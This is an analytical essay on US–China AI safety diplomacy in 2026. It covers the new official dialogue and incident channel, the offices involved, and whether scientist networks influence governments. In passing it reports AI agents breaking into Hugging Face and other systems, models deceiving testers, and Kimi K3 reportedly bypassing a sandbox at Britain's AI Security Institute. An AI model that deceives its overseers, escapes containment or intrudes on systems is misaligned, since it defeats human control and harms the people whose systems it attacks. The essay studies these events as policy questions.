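The next official dialogue grew out of trade negotiations. China announced it as a formal outcome of the May 2026 summit between Trump and Xi in Beijing, but the American government had issued no matching statement by June. The first session took place in September, during an eighth round of trade talks in the United States. United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) reports that Vice Premier He Lifeng and the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, chaired it. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes China's commerce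 ministry calling it the first AI dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism. The Geneva talks had been outside that mechanism.

Trump and Xi endorsed the arrangement at the White House a few days later. According to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the Chinese foreign ministry said they had agreed to "establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" and to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. The White House described much the same outcome but called the technology "super intelligence". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House claimed both leaders had agreed to use the term. The Chinese ministry still called the arrangement the "China-US AI Dialogue".

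Officials disagreed more about the dialogue's purpose. Bessent said it might cover uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Guo Jiakun, speaking for the foreign ministry in Beijing, presented it as part of a wider effort in which the United Nations should have a central role. The Trump administration had already rejected global governance of AI, so the two governments could agree to talk while wanting different outcomes.

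The next session was due in November, and United Daily News reported the 27th as the agreed date. In a speech that month, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. It is unclear whether the session took place, or who attended if it did.

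Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". This would extend the Lima agreement well beyond nuclear weapons. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions keeping AI under human control but names no limits on military systems. The American government hasn't explained whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the whole operation.

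The Chinese wording is closer to what the scientists ask for, because it isn't limited to the armed forces. But Xi had used almost the same phrase in his July speech, so it shows him repeating his government's position, not that the two presidents shared a fear. At the APEC summit in Shenzhen, Trump said of the technology, "We have to be careful." VOA also quotes him calling it "almost completely good". That same week the US Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

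### Who put AI on the agenda

The incidents of summer 2026 help explain the dialogue's subject but not its existence, because China announced it in May, before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. In June Asia Society expected the two governments to start with cybersecurity and biological misuse, and thought they would reach loss of control only "in the most optimistic scenario". By 21 September Bessent was describing a hotline meant to help the two sides agree on major risks such as out-of-control agents, according to Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話* (2026).

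Analysts also describe the channel as a response to events like these. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo suggests that governments might notify each other when an AI agent breaks into websites or other internet resources in either country. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, asked how either government would assure the other that such a break-in was not a deliberate attack. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams had worked through hypothetical crises of this kind, which may have made a hotline easier to accept. But officials would have known about hotlines without AI experts, since Washington and Moscow set one up in 1963.

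Companies supplied the incidents, but Dario Amodei's call for a slower pace, the best-known public one from a company head, came four months after the May announcement. Companies may have given private advice earlier. The balance of power may also have mattered. Kyle Chan of Brookings argues that Trump's confidence in the American lead gave him more freedom to approve talks. This realist explanation doesn't require anyone to have changed their mind about the danger.

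The main evidence that the scientists' contacts prepared the official talks is that both covered similar subjects. Bessent's list in September included the cyber and biological misuse that the IDAIS scientists had warned about in London that April. But governments have long worried about terrorists obtaining such weapons, so the overlap is weak evidence. Bessent had also criticised Bernie Sanders's April panel with Zeng Yi and Xue Lan before it met. He may have objected to the senator's initiative rather than the subject, but the Chinese scientists don't seem to have won him over.

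A Chinese article comes closer to documenting a link. In 华尔街见闻's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster, reports conversations with core participants in US–China Track 2 talks and with someone involved in the official negotiations on the Chinese side. The negotiator said that time had been very short in September and that the governments planned to take up specific problems in November. The article proposes three directions:

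- Common categories and grades of risk, including which kinds of model behaviour count as serious loss of control.
- Rules for reporting incidents, such as what each side must report, how quickly, and what happens if it fails to do so.
- A wider framework in which China takes a full part and more countries have a say.

The Brookings and Tsinghua Track 2 teams had already worked on the first of these, spending two rounds on the meaning of loss of control. But the article doesn't attribute the proposals to particular people, and Chinese regulators had introduced their own risk grades in 2025. The article is decent evidence that Chinese state media consulted unofficial participants about the talks, but it doesn't establish that the negotiators consulted them.

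### Topics on which the two countries' documents overlap

Siddiqui and colleagues tried to work out in advance what the two governments could usefully discuss. In April 2024 they collected 44 documents, 30 from China and 14 from the United States. The Chinese set included 13 company documents, state and party documents, and two proposed AI laws. The American documents came mostly from the executive branch, and the rest came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They left out international declarations and think-tank reports because they wanted to see what each country told a domestic audience.

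Researchers read each document line by line in its original language and labelled 241 Chinese and 189 American passages by the risk or policy they discussed. They rated the overlap on each topic as strong if most or all of the material agreed, moderate if there were important differences, and weak if most of it pointed to different understandings. Two researchers rated each case independently and settled disagreements by discussion. They did not calculate how often raters agreed, so readers can't tell how much the ratings depended on who made them.

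The strongest agreement was on fairly ordinary problems. Documents from both countries called for users to have information about AI systems and for those systems to work reliably. They also supported using AI to improve safety and consulting a range of people about policy. Privacy was the only category of risk with weak overlap.

The researchers rated the overlap on dangerous capabilities as moderate overall. It was quite strong for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but the two countries framed the risk differently. A Chinese safety test placed hazardous chemicals under "content security" alongside gambling and pornography, while Biden's executive order called for evaluating how much AI would help someone build a weapon. The researchers found some Chinese concern about self-replication and evasion of human control, but much more discussion of them in American documents.

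| Topic | Overlap in the documents of 2024 | Place in the official talks of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Information for users, and reliability | Strong | Not among the subjects officials named |
| Testing of models | Moderate | Bessent expected an exchange of best practices |
| Biological and cyber capabilities | Moderate overall | Bessent named their spread to non-state actors |
| AI that evades human control | Some Chinese concern, much more American | Bessent named uncontrollable agents |
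| Incident notification | Not a separate category | Leaders agreed on a channel |
| Military decisions | Not a separate category | Bessent reported an oral understanding |

Officials therefore chose subjects closer to national security rather than simply starting where their countries' documents agreed most. Siddiqui and colleagues had recommended that governments discuss dangerous capabilities and their spread to non-state actors, and leave ordinary product safety to standards bodies. However, nothing in the public accounts connects their study to the negotiators, and two rivals would probably have chosen these subjects anyway.

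The study is also not fully independent of the scientists' network. Siddiqui held a position at the Safe AI Forum, and Concordia AI's 2023 report was one of the study's two main sources of government documents. About 85% of the American passages came from the executive branch, many of them from Biden's executive order. By the time officials met in 2026, Chinese frameworks said far more about loss of control than they had in April 2024, and the main American text on the subject was no longer in force. The study is therefore best read as a record of the governments' earlier positions rather than those they held when they negotiated.

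### The offices that would have to listen

A leader who wants to act on experts' advice needs officials who can understand it and carry it out. Asia Society describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, where few people have both the skill to test advanced models and the power to make policy. It argues that this gap is a practical obstacle in addition to mistrust and rivalry, and that leaders may agree to set up a channel that nobody is able to run.

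| Office | What it offers | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| US Treasury | Access to Trump and the lead in the talks | A small staff for the job and little tradition of work on AI |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | The government's largest group of model testers | No power to regulate or block a release |
| US National Security Agency | Technical skill and political weight | As an intelligence agency, it is an awkward participant in early talks |
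| Chinese foreign ministry | Diplomatic experience and advice from Tsinghua scholars | Little technical capacity, and too low a rank to direct other ministries |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Power over AI services and a short route to top leaders | A focus on online content, algorithms and data |
| China AI Safety and Development Association | Scientists worried about catastrophe, and members who can test models | No authority to negotiate, and no testing of its own |

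Politics can weaken even offices with the right staff. In April 2026 the White House forced out the new head of the American testing centre, Collin Burns, four days after he started, because he had worked at Anthropic. In June officials reportedly told the centre to stop publishing its evaluations while the government carried out Trump's new executive order. The Energy Department has run classified tests of Anthropic's models for nuclear risks since 2024, but the June order focuses on cybersecurity.

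In China, worried scientists' easiest route to negotiators may have become less useful. Asia Society says the foreign ministry depends heavily on outside experts, including the Tsinghua institute that Xue Lan leads and where Fu Ying is honorary dean. That ministry ran the Geneva talks. He Lifeng, who led the Chinese side in September 2026, oversees finance and trade, and there is no similar record of him relying on those scholars. The scientists may still have been advising the government, but there is less reason to assume that their advice reached the negotiators.

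Triolo, whose work Asia Society draws on, told VOA that for the incident channel to work, each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, then agree with the other on a threshold for sharing them. He thought each would probably also need dedicated technical staff. Otherwise, an American official might receive an urgent message about an escaped AI agent and have no one available to judge whether it was true.

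Mutual suspicion could also hinder technical cooperation, even though the cooperation is meant to reduce it. Chinese researchers argue that they need access to a model to assess its safety, which American officials can easily take as a request for sensitive technology. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, one of the institutions able to test models, is on an American trade blacklist. Asia Society also says that US officials, including those at the testing centre, have so far not engaged seriously with China's AI safety community. It suggests watching whether China includes Zeng Yi in its delegation, which would be unusually clear evidence that one of the worried scientists had reached the official talks.

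## Whether the networks persuade governments or only each other

Chinese and Western AI scientists have met, agreed and signed statements, but a sceptic can still doubt that any government acted differently as a result. Research on unofficial diplomacy gives some support to that doubt. Kaye's *Rethinking Track Two Diplomacy* (2005), a study of security dialogues in the Middle East and South Asia, concludes that most writing on such dialogues overstates their impact. De Vries and Maoz note in *Tracking for peace* that researchers have rarely examined whether the many meetings between Israelis and Palestinians affected politics at all.

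### The sceptical argument

The case against the AI scientists' influence rests on four claims:

1. Organisers choose participants who already agree that AI could cause a catastrophe.
2. The statements these participants sign tell officials nothing new.
3. Where policy did change, other causes were enough to change it.
4. Governments drop the scientists' advice once it becomes costly.

The claims about causes and costs are the most important, because if they are true, it hardly matters who attended the meetings or what they signed.

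There is good evidence that the participants already agreed. IDAIS invites its guests, asks them to sign a text, and gets many of the same signatures each time. Founders Pledge, a charity adviser that has helped fund the Brookings and Tsinghua dialogue, acknowledges in its *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy* that unofficial dialogues can elevate one group of experts over the rest of their field. But this is a problem only if the scientists were the people who needed persuading. Four people who attended the official talks in Geneva in May 2024 said the Chinese delegation dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Officials clearly still needed persuading, and scientists who agree with each other are better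 placed to try than those who are still arguing.

The Geneva account also supports the claim that officials learned nothing new. Two months earlier, scientists had presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials, who reportedly welcomed them, but the delegation in Geneva gave no sign that those officials had learned anything. However, diplomats don't always say what their government believes. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". The delegation may have called the danger theoretical to avoid such a trap. Four months after Geneva, a Chinese government framework described AI that seeks power and competes with humans for control.

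A better objection is that officials can learn something about their rival from a statement even if they learn nothing about AI. An American official can read about deceptive models anywhere, but learns something about China from seeing Andrew Yao sign a warning about them. Founders Pledge adds that participants can notice who defers to whom at a meeting, and whether the other side treats a safety-minded scientist with respect. This is hard to learn from published papers. It is most useful to officials who already wonder what the other country thinks, and the two governments had few of them working on AI.

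The 2026 talks between Washington and Beijing are good evidence that causes other than the scientists' networks can move governments. In May, officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm in both capitals over Mythos, Anthropic's new model, had prompted discussions about reviving an emergency channel. Sullivan had urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue on AI and found them uninterested, but he said this had changed in the past few weeks. Mythos could find and exploit weaknesses in government and banking systems, which could worry officials whether or not they believed that humans might lose control of AI.

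Even so, an event can explain when a government acts without explaining what it does. Alarm over a powerful hacking tool could have led to tighter secrecy, a larger military programme or a ban on foreign access. The choice of a communication channel needs its own explanation, although hotlines were a familiar idea. Even if the sceptic is right that governments would have made the same choice without the dialogues, the dialogues may still have changed officials' minds and contributed to that choice.

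The claim about costs has held up best so far. Kalish reached a similar conclusion about the period before 2025, and neither government has since seriously limited its own AI development at the scientists' urging. At the APEC summit in November 2026, Trump said the United States would not allow "globalist" regulation of AI, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*. The next day his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, called America's lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, AsiaOne reports. An official who believes that will see any slowdown as dangerous.

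Governments accept economic losses and spend money for things they care about. In 2023 Chinese companies delayed their chatbots for months while the internet regulator finished its rules, according to CNA. The delay shows that Beijing can hold back a product it wants, but it isn't evidence of fear of catastrophe, because the rules were largely about content. Britain has also kept funding its AI institute through a change of government, although that costs far less than slowing an industry would.

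The sceptical argument is strong for Washington, where domestic causes can explain almost everything that happened. It is weaker for China, where official warnings about power-seeking AI came before anyone had observed such behaviour, so somebody must have introduced the idea. But that may have been Chinese experts who read foreign papers, in which case the dialogues would have contributed little.

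### Ideas kept for a crisis

Supporters of the dialogues answer most of these points by saying that the networks keep ideas and trust available until a crisis makes rulers want them. China Focus argues that a common vocabulary and a network of professional relationships will already be in place when political conditions shift.

Founders Pledge describes how unofficial talks might preserve progress through a change of government in the United States. Suppose official and unofficial talks both make progress, but then the president loses an election to someone with no interest in them. The unofficial talks continue, perhaps joined by officials who have just lost their jobs. When their party returns to power four years later, its diplomats don't have to start again. Unofficial participants can also test ideas that a government would be embarrassed to have rejected, so that officials only propose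 what the other side might accept.

Unofficial contacts have reportedly helped in at least one emergency. In 2020 parts of the Chinese military apparently feared that the United States was about to attack in the South China Sea. A former American policymaker told Founders Pledge that Chinese officials raised this fear through unofficial dialogues, and that Pentagon leaders heard of it and reassured their Chinese counterparts. The account depends on this one unnamed person. If accurate, it is evidence that such dialogues can carry an urgent message, but not that they can change a government's view of a technology.

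Trust may also matter less than supporters assume. Kaye argues that France began to cooperate with Germany after the Second World War because French leaders thought it served their interests, and that warmer feelings came decades later. On this view, the AI dialogues could succeed without building goodwill if they convinced officials that an accident in a rival's laboratory would hurt their own country. Personal trust is also hard to pass on, because a treasury secretary who reads a professor's report does not come to trust the professor's Chinese colleague as the professor does.

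The main problem with a theory of delayed effect is that it can excuse any failure. If governments ignore the scientists, its supporters can say that the crisis has not come yet or, if one has, that it was the wrong kind. To avoid this, supporters would have to say in advance what the networks have ready for governments to use, what counts as a crisis, and how soon after a crisis governments should use it.

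The events of 2026 offer a fair test of the theory that the networks influence governments. Mythos and the attack on Hugging Face alarmed both governments, which are now setting up a channel for AI incidents. The channel needs definitions of loss of control, practice with simulated crises, and people who know the other side, all of which the networks already had. The theory would fail this test if the channel had working definitions and reporting thresholds by the end of 2027, and its records and staff showed that negotiators had developed them without using the dialogues' texts or consulting their participants. A collapse of the channel over trade or Taiwan would be much weaker evidence against the theory, because nobody claims that good definitions can prevent a quarrel about something else.

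An example with invented figures shows why the deadline matters. Suppose the theory, if true, gives a 60% chance that a government will visibly use the networks' work within 18 months of a crisis, and that the chance is 15% if the theory is false. Someone who began at 50% would fall to 32% if nothing happened and rise to 80% if something did:

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.4}{0.5 \times 0.4 + 0.5 \times 0.85} \approx 0.32 \qquad \frac{0.5 \times 0.6}{0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.15} = 0.8$$

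A supporter who declines to name any date has no such figures, so silence from governments could never count against the theory.

Early evidence that the networks influence governments is mixed. Bessent said in November that the new dialogue would share methods for testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control and set up a direct line for serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. The unofficial teams had discussed much of this, but so had others working on the subject, so the overlap is weak evidence of influence. Slightly better evidence is that Chinese state media asked participants in unofficial talks about the November agenda. But finance and trade officials lead both delegations, and neither side is known to have consulted the people who had rehearsed AI crises.

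### Governments that use scientists

Another possibility is that governments listen to the scientists but mainly use them for their own purposes. Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) argues for scientist-led talks but warns that policymakers can "co-opt, re-frame or even blame" independent experts.

One reason governments support these networks is to take part in international meetings. That explains much of China's support for CnAISDA, whose members foreign scientists already know and respect. The association gives its scientists a platform and provides the government with representatives whom other countries find hard to refuse.

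Governments can also use dialogues to learn what a rival is thinking. Founders Pledge reports that organisers expect both sides to brief their governments afterwards. One interviewee said that some dialogues are "stacked with collectors" from China's security ministry and elsewhere. A scientist who wants Beijing to know that American experts are worried has no reason to mind if an intelligence officer passes that on. But a government may also use the dialogues to spread false information, for example by exaggerating what its models can do.

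The most damaging suspicion, which both governments hold, is that the other side is using safety to slow them down. Chinese state media voiced it about the American calls for a slower pace in September 2026. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden, doubts that China is as uninterested in advanced AI as it claims. The Los Angeles Times describes an American worry that Beijing will win concessions by presenting itself as the weaker party, as Washington believes it did in joining the World Trade Organization.

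Some evidence supports the American worry. Chinese contacts at the 2026 World AI Conference told Asia Society that if Washington really cared about safety, it would let them have more computing power, since laboratories short of chips are more likely to cut corners. That argument may be right, but it also serves their interest in getting more chips. Their most frequent request was for the United States to remove Chinese companies from its sanctions and export-control lists.

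Cold War governments tried to exploit such contacts. According to Founders Pledge, the Soviet and East German security services funded Western peace movements and placed agents in them, and a Reagan administration official called people at Pugwash "an unwitting tool of the Kremlin, if not worse". There is no public evidence that either government has used the AI dialogues this way. Neither country has slowed down, so if either meant to slow its rival, it has failed.

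A test for telling a used network from an influential one should look at cases where the scientists' advice conflicts with what the government already wanted. Three questions help:

- Did the government's position change after the contact, or did it only acquire better-known spokesmen?
- Does the government apply the advice at home, where it costs something and foreigners are unlikely to notice?
- What happens to the scientists when they disagree in public? A government that only uses them will stop inviting them, while one that has learned from them will sometimes give way.

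The evidence from China is mixed. CnAISDA's website is only in English, which suggests that the association is meant mainly for foreigners. Beijing's duties for developers of AI agents look more like real concern because they apply to Chinese companies, although nobody has shown that the dialogues led to them. It is hardest to tell whether Chinese scientists disagree with their government on AI, because they have seldom opposed it publicly, either out of caution or because they agree with it. The Trump administration has mostly avoided scientists with Chinese contacts, so it has hardly used them, let alone followed their advice.

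A government can use a network and still be influenced by it. In the 1980s the Soviet government found its scientists useful in the campaign against Reagan's missile shield, and the same scientists brought American seismologists to the main Soviet test site. Haas expected that experts whom officials call in for political cover would sometimes take policy further than the officials intended. CnAISDA may be a small example, since Beijing seems to have wanted representation and also got a launch document about catastrophic risk. But a network that depends on being useful to a government can lose its role when the government finds something more useful, as may be happening now that China leads its own international AI organisation.

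### The same years without the dialogues, or without the incidents

One way to compare the influence of the dialogues with that of the incidents is to imagine the years from 2023 to 2026 without one of them. In the first version, IDAIS never meets, the Brookings and Tsinghua dialogue ends in 2022, and Concordia AI works only inside China. Western scientists still publish their warnings, governments still hold their summits, and the incidents of 2026 still happen. In the second version, the dialogues take place as they did, but Mythos alarms nobody and no AI agents break into other people's systems. Although Mythos was a product, officials reacted to it much as they would to an accident, so it makes sense to count it with the incidents.

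| Official act | Without the dialogues | Without the incidents | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley summit and Biden's order, 2023 | Unchanged | Unchanged | High |
| Chinese safety frameworks, 2024 and 2025 | Probably similar | Unchanged | Low |
| Lima agreement on nuclear weapons, 2024 | Probably unchanged | Unchanged | Moderate |
| CnAISDA, 2025 | Perhaps later, with less about catastrophe | Unchanged | Moderate |
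| American order on model testing and White House accord, 2026 | Unchanged | Unlikely to have happened in 2026 | Fairly high |
| US–China AI dialogue and incident channel, 2026 | Probably similar | Later or not at all | Moderate |
| Third Chinese framework, 2026 | Probably similar | Published, without the passages on escaped models | Moderate |

The incidents influenced the events of 2026 much more than the dialogues did. This is clearest in Washington, where an administration that had dismissed AI safety started to act after it saw what the models could do.

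The estimate for the early Chinese frameworks is the least certain, and it matters most for the scientists' case. Chinese experts could have read about power-seeking AI without meeting anyone from abroad, and some had been writing about it since before 2023. But hearing the same warning in person from Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton may have made it easier for them to press the issue at home. An interview with one of the drafters could change this estimate considerably. The evidence that foreign contacts mattered is stronger for CnAISDA, whose founders came to lead it partly because of their reputation abroad.

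The comparison is somewhat unfair to the dialogues, because an incident can cause a visible reaction within days, while a change in how officials think may take years to show. It is also hard to estimate what would have happened without the dialogues, since many of the same people would have met at scientific conferences or while writing Bengio's report. If those meetings would have had the same effect, the dialogues mattered less than the wider community behind them. A sceptic about IDAIS could therefore still accept that scientists in general had influenced governments.

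The two causes may also have depended on each other. Without the scientists' earlier work, officials might have treated the attack on Hugging Face as ordinary hacking by a careless company, and few senators would have asked Hinton for a briefing if the attack hadn't happened. If so, the credit can't be divided between them in fixed shares. The second column of the table must then assume that only the dialogues were absent. If all the scientists' warnings had also been absent, the reaction of 2026 would probably have been narrower and more concerned with cybersecurity.

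### How AI compares with the cases that worked

In the earlier cases of pollution, ozone and nuclear arms, experts had more influence when several conditions held. AI meets some of these conditions and has come closer to meeting others since 2024.

Scientists can now measure parts of the harm, such as how often a model deceives its testers or escapes from a sealed test environment. Both American and Chinese models do this. CNA reports that researchers said Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, bypassed a sandbox at Britain's AI Security Institute. Evidence about Chinese models helps the scientists' case in Beijing, where officials could otherwise treat runaway AI as an American problem. But the chance of a permanent loss of control is still as hard to measure as the risk of nuclear war was, so officials have to choose between competing theories of what might happen.

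Experts only partly agree about AI risk. CNA quotes Brian Tse of Concordia as saying that Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" but differ in how they frame and rank them. That may be true of the experts he works with, but the wider profession is divided over how likely a catastrophe is. The missile-defence debate of the 1960s suggests that experts can succeed without a consensus if officials side with them, but officials can also side with their opponents.

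No AI scientist worried about catastrophe is known to have the kind of access to Xi Jinping or Donald Trump that Evgeny Velikhov had to Gorbachev during the Cold War. Contacts in Shanghai complained to Asia Society that AI diplomacy lacks a figure like Kissinger, with standing on both sides. Founders Pledge suggests that China's centralised system might allow a few well-placed people to change policy quickly, as happened in Moscow, but calls the comparison a major uncertainty. Centralisation also makes it harder for scientists to influence policy if the leader isn't interested.

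AI seems least like ozone in what countries would give up by acting. DuPont could sell substitutes for CFCs, but there is no substitute for being first to the most capable AI. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies said in May that American policymakers saw AI as a "winner-takes-all race" and had almost no wish for formal talks with China on governing it, according to the Los Angeles Times. Some proposals would require smaller sacrifices than others. Countries would give up little by telling each other about accidents and slightly more by sharing tests, while delaying a release could lose a company its lead. If the older cases are a guide, governments will accept these measures roughly in that order. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the limited results of the September summit may be close to the most that relations between the two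 countries allow, VOA reports.

AI now has a triggering event, which it lacked until 2026. In the ozone case, the Antarctic findings came two and a half years before a treaty with binding cuts. On that timetable, a comparable AI treaty would come at the end of 2028. But ozone negotiators already had a framework convention to build on, and the AI incidents have so far harmed few people.

Experts also had more success when leading states took up their ideas together. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) describes Trump and Xi taking different positions at the same summit in November. Britain supports common standards, but it can't take the place of the United States, because American companies make the most capable models. On balance, these conditions make narrow agreements on accidents and misuse more likely than limits on how fast anyone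 develops AI.

### Proposals for carrying research into policy

China Focus argues that research cooperation between the two countries is stronger than the channels connecting it to policymakers, and proposes three ways to improve those channels.

The first proposal is to appoint people to link the unofficial dialogues to the bodies that write technical standards, the National Institute of Standards and Technology in the United States and TC260 in China. This would not require a treaty, and definitions that experts have already compared could go straight into official documents. But the two bodies have different powers. American standards are often voluntary, while Chinese ones can become binding quickly. The same definition could therefore restrict Chinese companies but be optional for American ones, and Chinese officials who already expect a trap would notice the difference.

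One idea discussed in Shanghai might avoid that problem. According to Asia Society, speakers at a session there suggested that the two countries keep their own rules and agree only on how to describe incidents, report them and decide which are urgent. They cited the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, under which the American and Soviet navies followed common procedures while remaining rivals. The Brookings and Tsinghua glossary, with its separate definitions, would suit this approach. Both countries would still need staff who can apply the categories during an emergency.

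China Focus also proposes that governments hire people from the dialogues, as Britain did when Jade Leung joined its institute. Unlike a report, a person can explain, adapt and defend an idea in meetings. But the White House removed the new head of the American testing centre after four days because he had worked at Anthropic, and someone with years of Chinese contacts would be an easier target. New officials may also leave with the government that appointed them. Founders Pledge thinks some dialogues lean slightly liberal and recommends including more conservatives, partly so that a change of president does less damage.

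The third proposal is for participants to brief officials regularly. It is the cheapest of the three, since Founders Pledge puts the usual cost of a dialogue session at $100,000 to $300,000, including briefings before and after it. Experience with peace talks suggests that organisers often neglect this work. *Oslo and Its Aftermath* found that specialists in Israeli–Palestinian dialogues planned little for how their ideas would reach politicians, and that nobody had validated their beliefs about what helps. Inclusive Peace (2023) found that irregular funding, poor coordination between organisers and a perception that the meetings were superficial made it harder to pass ideas on. Its interviewees gave few details in their examples of success.

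Briefings could also make the dialogues harder to hold. China Focus wants Washington to value the dialogues as a source of intelligence, which may win over American sceptics but could make Chinese participants more guarded, or lead Beijing to stop them attending. Briefings also help only if officials want them, and the officials most likely to accept an invitation already worry about AI. The organisers would therefore have to reach the trade and finance officials who now run the talks.

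Organisers could make any of these proposals easier to judge by keeping a dated record of whom they briefed and what they said, and releasing it after a few years. This would take little effort, and officials might tolerate it if the delay were long enough. Researchers could then compare the record with what governments did next, instead of relying on the organisers' memories.
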